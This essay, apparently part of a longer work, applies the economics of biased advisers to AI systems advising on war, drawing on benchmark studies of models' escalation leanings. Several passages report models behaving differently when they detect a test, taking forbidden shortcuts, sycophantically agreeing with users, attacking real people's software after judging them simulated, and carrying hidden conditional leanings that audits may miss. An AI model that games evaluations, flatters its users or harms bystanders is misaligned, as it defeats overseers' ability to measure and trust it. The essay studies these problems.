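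An example in *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) shows how large the benefit can be. A board has to fill a post for five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to it in each term. A more able candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite policy, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its views. For a single term it would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms it does better to start with the able one, because even if he disagrees with the board, he will follow its policy for three terms to keep the post. He then follows it half the time in the fourth term and does what he likes in the fifth. The board can expect a total of about 4.2, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate.

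When career concerns keep advisers honest, their advice reveals nothing about their preferences. In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2019) study a leader who is unsure of both an adviser's ability and her integrity. If advisers care enough about their careers, biased and unbiased ones both tell the truth. The leader then gets good advice and learns how able each adviser is, but can't tell which ones are biased. When advisers care less about their careers, the biased ones sometimes lie, which makes them wrong more often and so reveals their bias.

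Suppose the file is right three times in four, and half of all advisers are biased towards attacking. If everybody reports the file honestly, both kinds of adviser are right equally often, so a correct recommendation leaves the chance that an adviser is unbiased at 50 per cent. If the biased ones say "attack" on half of the discouraging files, they are right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a correct recommendation raises the chance that its adviser is unbiased to 55 per cent. A leader who keeps the advisers who were right will then have a slightly larger share of unbiased advisers in the next crisis. Pavesi and Scotti find that lying helps in this way only if biased advisers lie more than unbiased ones. When Morris's honest adviser lies to protect his good name, the leader finds it harder to tell who is able, and that outweighs what the leader learns about integrity.

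Pavesi and Scotti also dispute Morris's most pessimistic conclusion. If the leader is unsure of advisers' ability as well as their bias, advice can stay informative however much advisers care about their careers, because being right improves their reputation. But the leader has to find out who was right. Everybody sees the result of an attack, while a leader who accepts a warning against attacking may never learn whether the attack would have worked. Fear of being proved wrong therefore probably disciplines advisers who recommend force more than those who recommend restraint.

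### Telling a sincere reversal from a staged one

When a hawk advises against an attack, the president should ask how much she would have wanted it. Suppose she values the credit from one staged warning at 1. She might give up a raid that she values at 0.5, but not a war that she values at 10. Her advice against a war she has wanted for ten years is therefore unlikely to be staged, while her advice against a raid may be. Morris similarly finds that honest advisers lose their incentive to lie when the present decision matters enough.

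An adviser who has been building up trust will also wait until the stakes are high to exploit it. If the minister opposed several small raids last year and now calls for war, the president should not count her opposition to the raids in her favour. If the minister secretly works for the neighbour, the president is wrong about which way she leans, and her advice against the great war could be a lie she has been saving for a decision this important.

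Dissent is more credible when the adviser loses more by it than she could hope to gain later. Cyrus Vance, the only one of Carter's senior advisers to oppose the hostage rescue, resigned over it. He gave up his influence by leaving, so he is unlikely to have been trying to increase it. But he was a known dove, so his objection, though sincere, was expected. A hawk who resigned over the same mission would have given Carter much stronger evidence that it would fail. Leaders shouldn't penalize dissent to test its sincerity, however, because honest advisers with doubts would also keep quiet.

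A long record of good advice is weak evidence of an adviser's honesty if all of it concerned small matters. Earlier occasions when she gave up something she badly wanted are stronger evidence, and so is the direction of her mistakes. An honest but hawkish adviser with imperfect information should err towards force about as often as her known leaning would predict. A run of mistaken warnings, all against operations she cared little about, suggests that she staged them.

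Reasons that someone else can check give the best protection. Johnson, for instance, could have put Clifford's questions about Vietnam to the Joint Chiefs himself. Morris notes that reputation can enforce honesty if an adviser can prove afterwards what she saw. A hawk who stages dissent has to argue for restraint from a file that favours attacking, and a second official who reads the file may notice the mismatch. Checking doesn't work for judgements that no document can confirm, such as a feeling that the neighbour's generals were bluffing.

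The president could also ask for unsigned memos, so that advisers could not use them to build or protect a reputation. But then the president would not know that an argument for restraint came from a hawk, and could not give it extra weight.

The credibility of advice also depends on how long the adviser expects to stay. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia (2026), in *Le Bureau des Légendes*, model double agents who serve two rival intelligence agencies, and find that the arrangement always collapses, partly because cooperation breaks down as the end becomes foreseeable. A minister about to retire has no future influence to protect. If she is a hawk, she is free to recommend the war she wants, so the president should discount that advice more than before. If she advises against war, she can't be trying to earn the president's trust for next time.

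## Reading an AI adviser whose leaning is measured or hidden

Researchers can measure the leaning of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, before a leader has to rely on its advice. They can give the model hundreds of invented crises, then change the neighbouring country's name in each one and ask again, which a president cannot do with a defence minister. Armed forces are already buying such advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American defence contracts for systems built on language models, including Thunderforge, a planning and war-gaming tool meant first for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

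### How often each system recommends force

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Putting different countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty unequal and therefore void, and the disputed area holds important natural resources. The model must advise the state either to accept the treaty or to occupy the area quickly and negotiate from there.

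Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation most often, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most restrained. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but mostly chose to threaten force when that was also an option. In the intervention scenarios, which included disaster relief as well as military action, both Llama models and Qwen2 chose the highest level of involvement about half the time or more. GPT-4o advised staying out in 29 per cent of cases. Only the differences on escalation were statistically significant.

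The same model's advice could also be hawkish for one government and dovish for another. Gemini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half of the two-option scenarios, but no model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. A conference version of the study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added a DeepSeek model but otherwise used models from the same generation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 nuclear scenarios, asking every question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly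 all of these answers were threats. The average was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, although some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

A single label such as "hawk" describes these systems poorly. Gemini chose not to escalate in 58 per cent of its answers, more than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent. In a separate set of scenarios, it refused to cooperate on arms control 69 per cent of the time. A leader would need a measurement of the model's leaning on the kind of decision at hand.

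Some models also lean for or against particular countries. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) compared four mostly small models with the records of the UN Security Council. In one test, a model voted as a permanent member on 66 failed draft resolutions, and they compared its votes with the real ones. Across five tests, the models placed China and Russia further towards opposition than the reference point, and Britain, France and the United States further towards support. A president facing Russia might therefore be consulting a hawk by belief, a model that predicts more Russian resistance than the record justifies.

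One of the tests is less convincing. Choi and colleagues told the models that a resolution had been vetoed, when in fact it had passed, and asked who had vetoed it. The models mostly named Russia. But Russia has cast more vetoes than any other member since the Cold War, so even an unbiased adviser could sensibly guess Russia.

### From a rate to a likelihood ratio

Both benchmarks by Jensen and colleagues do not specify correct answers, because experts disagree about what a state should do. The benchmarks measure how often a system recommends force, but a president deciding how much weight to give its dissent also needs to know how often it is right.

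Suppose two systems each recommend attacking in 70 per cent of test cases, and attacks would succeed in half of the cases. System A recommends 90 per cent of the attacks that would succeed and 50 per cent of those that would fail. System B recommends 72 per cent and 68 per cent. They would score as equally hawkish on a benchmark. But A advises against 50 per cent of the attacks that would fail and only 10 per cent of those that would succeed, so its "don't attack" has a likelihood ratio of 5 and would lower the president's estimate of the chance of success from 60 to 23 per cent. B's "don't attack" has a ratio of about 1.1 and would lower the estimate only to 57 per cent.

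To tell the two apart, the president's staff could collect 100 attacks that succeeded and 100 that failed, remove the names and dates so that the system can't simply recall the outcomes, and count its recommendations. A minister's whole career might include a dozen comparable decisions. Even 200 cases leave a wide margin of error. If A wrongly advises against 10 of the 100 successful attacks, its true error rate could be about 5 to 18 per cent, and the ratio could therefore be about 3 to 10. Governments also tend to launch attacks that look promising, so the sample would contain too few of the doubtful cases in which a leader most needs advice.

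Staff can also change one fact in the file and see whether the advice changes. *The Prompt War* (2025) describes such an experiment, with 640 versions of a decision about whether to intervene and 100 answers to each. High domestic support and a high chance of victory made models most likely to intervene. Factors against intervening, such as deaths and international condemnation, had about half as much effect.

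Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, ran a similar test on 20 recent models. Each rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given five factors that could each be high or low. The chance of success mattered most, with about twice the effect of domestic support. A system's warning can be useful if it reflects the chance of success, but if it reflects domestic support, it may tell the president only that the war is unpopular, which the president already knows. Removing the polling from the file and asking again would show which it was, a test that would not work on a minister who had already seen the polls.

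Asking the same question repeatedly is useful in a more limited way. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs of a model agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who asks such a system only once may therefore hear a dissent that it would not repeat. That dissent is weak evidence, like a warning from a minister who sometimes misreads the file.

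Five answers from one system are not independent either, because every run has the same training and reads the same file. Johnson's Wise Men had a similar problem after hearing the same briefings. But the split between the answers can still help, because a system that recommends attacking in three runs out of five is probably closer to changing its advice than one that recommends it every time.

### A bias the reader can subtract

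Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight language models the minister's part in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw the right number, between 0 and 1, and sent one message to a receiver. Its instructions assigned it a preferred choice for the receiver that was higher than the right number, and the gap between the two is its bias. In the earlier example of a border force of up to 100,000 troops, a bias of 0.12 would mean preferring 12,000 more troops than the right number.

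In theory, such an adviser can credibly report only whether the right number is below or above 26,000. The models' reports were far more informative, typically giving the true number plus the model's bias. If the right force was 40,000, the report would be 52,000. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of the true number plus the bias.

The table measures information on a scale from 0 (the message reveals nothing) to 1 (the message reveals which of 20 equal intervals contains the true number).

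| Bias | Equivalent in troops | Most ranges possible in theory | Information in theory | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4,000 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 8,000 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 12,000 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The last column leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its messages. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

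A president who knows the bias can subtract 12,000 from the system's recommendation. A recommendation for a large force is then as useful as one for a small force, so the president need not wait for advice that goes against the system's leaning. Subtraction fails only near the top of the scale. If the system cannot recommend more than 100,000 troops, it will recommend 100,000 whenever the right number is above 88,000.

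Crawford and Sobel's minister would spoil this arrangement by adding more once she expected the president to subtract. The models didn't do this, but some could probably learn to. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the theory allowed, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages. The other four almost never did.

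Vagueness would also have increased the models' losses here. The simulated receiver worked out what each message meant from the model's other messages, so it could undo a constant exaggeration. With a bias of 0.12, stating the number plus the bias gives the sender an average loss of 0.014, compared with 0.050 for using the two ranges from the theory. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness lowers the sender's loss. A developer who rewarded a system whenever the president sent more troops might well teach it to exaggerate further.

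A leader can subtract a known bias from a numerical estimate, but not from a yes or no. Suppose a hawkish system overestimates an attack's chance of success by 20 percentage points and recommends attacking whenever its own estimate is above 50 per cent. The president would attack only if the corrected estimate were above 50 per cent. If the system reports 65 per cent, the president can correct this to 45 and hold back. If it says only "attack", the president learns that the corrected estimate is above 30 per cent, which could justify either decision. If it says "don't attack", the corrected estimate is at most 30 per cent, so the president should hold back. A leader who asks for a one-word answer therefore has to rely on advice against the system's leaning again, and would do better to ask for the number.

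The president also cannot subtract an unknown bias. If the system reports 65 per cent and might be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, the right figure is either 45 or 85. The average of the two possible biases is zero, so correcting for it leaves the figure at 65. The staff could estimate the bias by asking the system questions whose answers they already know, provided that it answers the same way in a real crisis.

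### When the test changes the answer

Chupilkin gave each model the same decisions twice, the second time adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale. All 20 models became less willing, but by very different amounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell by 5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 27 to almost zero.

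The sentence also changed which fact had the largest effect on the models. It was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 of them with it. A leader therefore can't correct a test result by adding 13 points back, because the system may be using a different rule in the test. Few real testers would tell a system so bluntly that it is being tested, and Chupilkin does not treat the result as evidence of deception.

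Models may suspect they are being tested without being told. The developer Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. A leader would need that estimate to correct a leaning measured in tests.

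In a small experiment reported in peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at a task, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and it concerned cheating rather than war. If the difference is real, though, a test method that worked on one version of a system could fail on the next.

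A system can also make the opposite mistake and take a real crisis for an exercise. During a British cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A leader therefore can't learn a system's leaning just by asking.

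An AI adviser's leaning can also shift when it doesn't suspect a test. Drinkall ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models and found that their average tolerance for civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Questioning the models once at the start of a crisis would not have revealed this. Conversation can have a similar effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked ChatGPT-5.5 20 times how to split a £97 prize between a person and a charity, and it gave the charity everything each time. When it advised real people in a chat, the amounts it suggested averaged £37, almost the same as human advisers suggested. If a hawkish system accommodated its user in the same way, a dovish president could hear it recommend restraint and mistake the accommodation for advice against its leaning.

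### When the surprise is about the adviser

Suppose tests suggest that a system behaves like the dove in the earlier example, who recommended 40 per cent of the attacks that would succeed and 5 per cent of those that would fail. The tests may be wrong, and if they are, the system will behave in a real crisis like the hawk, who recommended 95 and 60 per cent of the same two groups. The president gives the valley attack a 60 per cent chance of success, and the system then recommends it.

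| Chance beforehand that the system is really a hawk | Likelihood ratio of "attack" | Chance of success after "attack" | Chance that it is a hawk after "attack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 92% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 87% | 26% |
| 25% | 2.9 | 81% | 51% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 76% | 76% |
| 100% | 1.6 | 70% | 100% |

A 10 per cent doubt about the system's leaning nearly halves the strength of its advice against that leaning. Surprising advice may only mean that people misjudged the adviser, as they may have misjudged a hawkish leader who makes peace. If a system thought to be a dove says "attack", it may be a hawk, since a hawk would say this three times as often as a dove. When the two leanings are equally likely, "attack" and "don't attack" are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, each with a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, so neither counts as advice against type.

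A developer, a contractor or a foreign intelligence service might also have deliberately trained the system to seem moderate in ordinary use and to favour force only in certain crises. Chupilkin cites research suggesting that models can keep such conditional behaviour after safety training.

Auditors can look for undisclosed aims of this kind before a government starts using a system. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, treats such audits as one part of oversight, along with monitoring systems in use and investigating incidents. Suppose an audit would catch three out of four hidden hawks and never wrongly flag a dove. If the system passes, the chance that it is a hidden hawk falls from 10 to 2.7 per cent, and the likelihood ratio of its "attack" recovers from 4.3 to 6.4. But a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test could be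 the one the audit misses. Monitoring may not catch it later either. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports from its tests of unreleased systems that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Chupilkin recommends comparing open tests with less obvious ones. A government could do this by mixing test cases, formatted like real requests, into the system's everyday work. If the system recommends force just as often in both kinds of test, the president has better reason to trust the measured leaning. The comparison still wouldn't reveal a leaning that appears only in a crisis unlike any of the test cases.

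### How people and models treat a biased adviser

Leaders may soon read much of their advice through other AI systems that sort and summarise it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six recent models deal with advice that may be meant to mislead them. The advice came from another model with a hidden goal, either to help or to harm. The models being tested had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose the best deal from online listings that included a scam, or pick the right repair for faulty code.

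Working alone, the models succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. Harmful advice lowered this by an average of 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 20. Models that did well alone were not significantly better at resisting bad advice. There were only 24 tasks, so the results for individual models are rough.

The models could often tell good advice from bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate a suggested action from −1 to 1 before taking it, the models gave harmful suggestions negative ratings on average and helpful ones positive ratings. But the models didn't use this judgement unless made to, so the researchers wrote a program that used the ratings to keep a running estimate of how useful the adviser was, and weighed it against the model's own ability. The program restored success under harmful advice to about the level the models reached alone, and kept most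 of the benefit of helpful advice. A president whose staff use AI to summarise recommendations could ask for a similar rating of each one before seeing the summary.

People who consult chatbots may misjudge them in another way. In the study by Maier and colleagues, 572 participants decided about the £97 after talking to ChatGPT, after talking to another person, or alone. Participants found the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the average donation did not differ significantly between the groups. Those who thought their adviser had agreed with them and reassured them also tended to find the adviser less manipulative, whether it was a chatbot or a person. If leaders react the same way, they will give the most credit to advice that confirms their plans, but the case for advice against type depends on giving extra credit to some unwelcome advice.

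None of these studies tested political leaders, or anyone playing a leader, with an AI adviser whose leaning they knew. Robinson and colleagues hid the adviser's goal, and participants in the donation study were not told which way the chatbot leaned. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues leave to future research whether models' tendencies change human decisions. Researchers could tell officials how often a system recommends force when force would succeed and when it would fail, then show them advice against its leaning and record how far their estimates move. Participants in Montanari and Nunnari's ball-guessing game adjusted their estimates too little even when such advice was certain to be right, so publishing a system's leaning may not be enough to make a leader use that information well.

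## Choosing or setting an adviser's leaning

A leader who appoints a minister also chooses the minister's leaning, and a leader who writes an AI system's instructions can try to set its leaning directly. Letterie and Swank conclude that the best single adviser shares the leader's leaning, but they assume that the adviser already knows the facts. Most real advisers have to find them.

### Disagreement and effort

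Che and Kartik model an adviser who has to search for information. An early version of their paper gives the example of a general and her advisers who all want to win at the lowest cost but disagree about how strong the enemy is.

Suppose the president has to decide how many troops to send and expects the right number to be 50,000, give or take 10,000. The defence minister has the same aims but expects it to be 60,000. She may find evidence about as reliable as the president's own estimate. She can hide it but can't falsify it. The harm from a wrong number grows with the square of the error, so if an error of 1,000 troops does 1 unit of harm, an error of 10,000 does 100 units.

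If she finds nothing, the president will send about 50,000, which she thinks is 10,000 too few. If she shows the president evidence, both will move halfway towards it, shrinking their disagreement to 5,000. She expects the evidence to support her, so persuading the president is worth 75 to her (100 minus 25). The evidence also reduces her own uncertainty, which is worth another 50. She therefore has two and a half times as much reason to search as a like-minded minister, who would gain only the 50.

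But she won't show everything she finds. After any evidence, she still wants 5,000 more troops than the president does. She hides evidence that would lower the president's number by up to 10,000 and shows evidence that would lower it further, because without it the president would send too many even in her view. The president knows this and treats her silence as a sign that she is hiding something. A president who thinks she finds evidence half the time sends about 48,500 troops when she shows none. Che and Kartik call this response to silence prejudice, and wanting to avoid it gives her another reason to search.

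With these figures, she hides about 37 per cent of what she finds. If she and a like-minded minister each found evidence half the time, she would be worth about a fifth less to the president than that minister. She makes up the difference if her extra effort raises her success rate to about 63 per cent. Che and Kartik prove that a small disagreement is always better than none, because a minister who disagrees only slightly hides very little, but they do not prove this for a large disagreement.

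The result depends on why the minister disagrees. A minister who preferred to send more troops than the president on the same facts would have no such hope of persuading the president, and a small difference of that kind isn't clearly useful. The most useful minister might be one who expects the enemy to be strong but is sparing with troops. If she expected 60,000 troops to be right but preferred to send 5,000 fewer than the president on the same facts, the two would agree exactly after seeing the evidence. She would hide nothing, and her reason to search would still be 50% stronger than a like-minded minister's.

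The president also has to keep the final decision. A minister who could send 60,000 troops on her own authority would have nobody to persuade, and her gain from finding evidence would fall from at least 125 to 50.

An AI system may have none of these motives, and the president's staff can set how many documents it searches and for how long. Che and Kartik find that a like-minded adviser is best when effort is fixed, so telling the system to disagree would be useful only if it made the system search more thoroughly. The staff could test this by counting the relevant documents the system finds with and without that instruction.

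### For and against a contrarian

In *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, Evans and Reiche (2023) compare a conformist adviser, who is biased towards what the leader would do without advice, with a contrarian, who is biased against it. If the adviser can obtain only coarse information, the contrarian gathers more of it and is the better choice. The contrarian is also better if the adviser can hide evidence but not falsify it, because he has less reason to hide evidence against the leader's plan.

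If the adviser knows everything, or can easily learn fine detail, the better choice of adviser depends on how often close decisions arise. In the yes-or-no example where the leader's leaning was 0.2, the hawk at 0.9 wrongly supported attacks when θ, which measures how well the attack would go, was between −0.9 and −0.2. The dove at −0.5 wrongly opposed them when θ was between −0.2 and 0.5. These ranges were equally wide, so the two advisers were equally useful when every value of θ was equally likely. If most attacks would turn out neither very well nor very badly, the dove makes more mistakes, and this slightly hawkish leader should choose the hawk. If attacks usually end in either quick victory or disaster, the hawk makes more mistakes and the leader should choose the dove.

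A president who expects the neighbour's garrison either to run or to fight to the last man has more reason to want a contrarian adviser than a president who expects something in between.

### Adding a second adviser

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, ask whether a leader should consult two biased experts who both know the truth and hear each other's advice. If their biases point the same way, the second expert adds nothing. In one of the paper's examples, scaled to a force of up to 100,000 troops, one expert wants 2,500 more than the leader and the other about 11,000 more. A leader who consults only the milder expert typically misses the right number by about 9,000. If the leader consults both, the typical error is about 16,000 in the equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan work out, so the leader would do better to ignore the more biased one.

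Consulting two advisers with opposed biases always helps unless both are extreme. Two advisers who would each reveal nothing alone can together reveal the exact truth over part of the range. A hawk who exaggerates the force needed gives the dove a reason to correct her. If both are so extreme that they would always ask for the most or the least force, neither can believably correct the other.

A second hawkish adviser can still be useful if each adviser might be wrong. In *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb find that a second expert with the same bias can help when the experts have imperfect information and compete to carry out a task. Ministers read different reports and make different mistakes, so Krishna and Morgan's case against a second hawk is probably too strong for a real cabinet.

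Migrow and colleagues show that a second adviser can also make the first one less honest. Suppose the right force could be anything up to 100,000 troops, and the president and an intelligence chief each have one piece of evidence that points to a large or a small force. The chief wants 11,000 more troops than the president does. If the chief's evidence points to a small force but he says it points to a large one, the president sends 25,000 more troops than if the chief had told the truth. That force would be 14,000 larger than the chief wants, while the force he gets by telling the truth is only 11,000 smaller than he wants, so he tells the truth.

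Now suppose the president also consults a political ally whose evidence is nearly as good. He gives each report less weight, so the same lie adds only about 20,000 troops. The chief would rather lie and get 9,000 more troops than he wants than tell the truth and get 11,000 too few, so he lies. The president does better to consult only the chief. If the chief wanted more than 12,500 extra troops, he would lie even when consulted alone, and the president should consult the ally instead.

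Migrow and colleagues mention Obama, who kept Robert Gates, as an example of a leader who valued expertise over alignment. Obama also consulted Joe Biden, who was closer to his own view on Afghanistan, so the case doesn't illustrate the advice to drop the ally. They also argue that Dominic Cummings, a political ally whom Boris Johnson made his most senior adviser, discouraged other advisers from speaking honestly. But Cummings had dismissed another minister's adviser, and officials may simply have feared for their jobs.

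A leader may be able to get more candid advice without replacing the adviser. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, study a company whose regional manager wants more factory capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. In their main example, if headquarters first publishes an exact forecast, the manager can credibly distinguish five levels of local readiness after bad news but cannot distinguish any after good news. If the forecast is deliberately vaguer, the manager can distinguish four levels after bad news and two after good news, which serves headquarters better. If a defence minister becomes keener on war when a foreign ally seems likely to join, a president might similarly get franker advice by asking her before the ally replies.

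### Telling a system to argue as a hawk

A hawkish minister who advises against attacking is giving up a war she wants, which is one reason to believe her. The president's staff could also give an AI system the file on the valley and tell it to argue as a hawk. If it still advises against attacking, the president may be tempted to treat its warning like the minister's, even though the system is only playing a part and gives up nothing. Its warning is evidence only if it is more likely to advise against attacks that would fail than against attacks that would succeed.

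The staff can measure this on past attacks, as with any system's leaning, but they have to give the system the hawkish instruction during the test. It might refuse good and bad attacks about equally often, either because its training makes it reluctant to recommend killing regardless of the facts or because it sometimes stops following the instruction.

Developers can also try to train a leaning into a system, but it may not carry over to every kind of question. A model trained to be hawkish in policy debates might give its ordinary advice when it reads a military file. If that advice were against war, a president who believed it came from a hawk would give it too much weight. The staff should therefore test the leaning on files like the one the system will advise on, whether the leaning comes from training or from instructions.

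The staff could also run one system twice on the same file, once as a hawk and once as a dove. Suppose the two runs behave like the hawk and dove in the earlier tables, whose "don't attack" advice had likelihood ratios of 8 and about 1.6. If both runs advise against attacking and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to about 12.7, and the chance of success falls from 60 to 11 per cent.

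But both runs use the same model and file. If the dove refuses whenever the hawk does, its refusal adds no information, and the pair is worth only 8.

| Hawkish run | Dovish run | How often, if the attack would succeed | How often, if it would fail | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attack" | "Attack" | 40% | 5% | 92% |
| "Attack" | "Don't attack" | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| "Don't attack" | "Don't attack" | 5% | 40% | 16% |

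The two runs disagree in 55 per cent of cases, and the president learns nothing from them in those cases. If a failed war does as much harm as a successful one does good, the pair is worth 0.33 to the president, the same as the hawkish run alone. A single run with a neutral instruction is worth 0.40. Adding that neutral run to the pair would split the middle row into files with an 80 per cent chance of success and files with a 36 per cent chance, but the president could learn as much by asking the system once for a well-tested probability.

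To find out whether the runs are independent, the staff can check whether the dove ever recommends an attack that the hawk advises against. Independent runs would produce this combination in 2 per cent of cases. If it never appears in several hundred tests, the staff should treat the two refusals as one.

### A leaning towards whoever is asking

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want, is also a leaning, but its direction depends on the user, so the same system can give hawkish advice to a president who wants war and the opposite advice to one who doesn't.

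Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested how a user's stated choice affects agreement in 106 models, using yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. When the user asked neutrally whether an option was the better choice, the models agreed 48 per cent of the time. When the user first said "I've settled on" that option, agreement rose by an average of 24 percentage points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. That increase is nearly half of the 52 per cent of answers in which the models had not agreed when asked neutrally.

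Suppose a system behaves like the neutral adviser in the earlier tables, except that it drops half of its objections when the president announces a wish to attack. It then agrees with 90 per cent of the attacks that would succeed and 60 per cent of those that would fail. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, down from 4, and raises the chance of success from 60 per cent to 69 instead of to 86. Its objection still has a ratio of 4, because the system objects half as often to both kinds of attack.

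Sycophancy therefore always weakens agreement here, but it strengthens disagreement only if the system gives in on close cases and keeps objecting when the evidence is strong. Such a system would behave more like the hawk, whose objection had a ratio of 8. Parikh's questions had no right answers, so they can't show which pattern is more common.

The wording of the question can also cause an objection. Many newer models agreed less often when the user ended with "right?" than when the user asked neutrally. For Claude Fable 5, agreement fell by 32 points after "right?" but rose by 14 after "maybe?". GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" and 48 points more after "I've settled on it". These models were still sycophantic, since they gave way to a plainly stated preference. If the president asks "We should attack, right?" and the system says no, the president should have someone ask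 again in neutral words, and once more as if the president had decided against attacking. The objection is much better evidence if the system still advises against attacking both times.

Asking an AI adviser "Are you sure?" is a poor test of its advice. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that this sort of pushback activates components in the model that suppress its original correct answer in favour of a revised one. An AI adviser that changes its mind when the president expresses doubt may therefore have found no new fault in the plan.

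Sycophantic advice can still be useful if it includes arguments the user had not considered. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants economic and social decisions, asked which way they were leaning, and let some of them talk to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet talking to the chatbot moved people away from their leaning on average, and made them more accurate when there was a correct answer. 82 per cent of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

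When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the gap grew to 59 points and people moved less from their initial leaning, but they still didn't become more extreme than those who had no chatbot. The standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, whose sycophancy showed no clear rise over time. None of the participants was deciding on a war or had a public position to defend. Still, the experiment suggests that a president should ask a system for its reasons as well as its verdict, because advice that mostly agrees can still contain a few good objections.

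### Who controls the setting

A cabinet can use an assigned leaning only if it knows what the leaning was when the system gave its advice. Suppose the defence ministry runs the system and tells the cabinet that the system argues as a hawk. When the system advises against attacking, the cabinet lowers its estimate of the chance of success from 60 to 16 per cent. But if an official has secretly told the system to argue as a dove, the cabinet should lower its estimate only to 49 per cent.

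Even the possibility of such a change weakens the warning, as any doubt about a system's leaning does. If the cabinet sees a one-in-four chance that somebody has switched the instruction, the warning should lower its estimate of the chance of success only to 34 per cent. Past tests offer little protection, because an official who wants to prevent this particular war can wait to change the setting until the file on the valley arrives.

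Even without changing the instruction, the official can run the hawk several times and pass on only a refusal, because its answers can vary from one run to the next. If the runs varied independently, five attempts would produce at least one refusal in 23 per cent of the cases where an attack would succeed and 92 per cent of those where it would fail, a ratio of 4. With twenty attempts the ratio would be 1.6, no better than a dove's warning. Real runs are less independent, so he would need more attempts.

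A supplier can change a system in ways that its instructions don't show. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced sycophancy by disabling a small set of components, and the models' factual accuracy hardly changed. This could help a government that wants a franker adviser. But altering the same components for another purpose might also leave accuracy intact, so a test of factual knowledge could fail to detect the change.

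A president who has already decided against war could also show parliament a warning from a "hawkish" AI system without revealing its instructions or how many times the staff ran it. Parliament should give that warning no more weight than the president's own argument.

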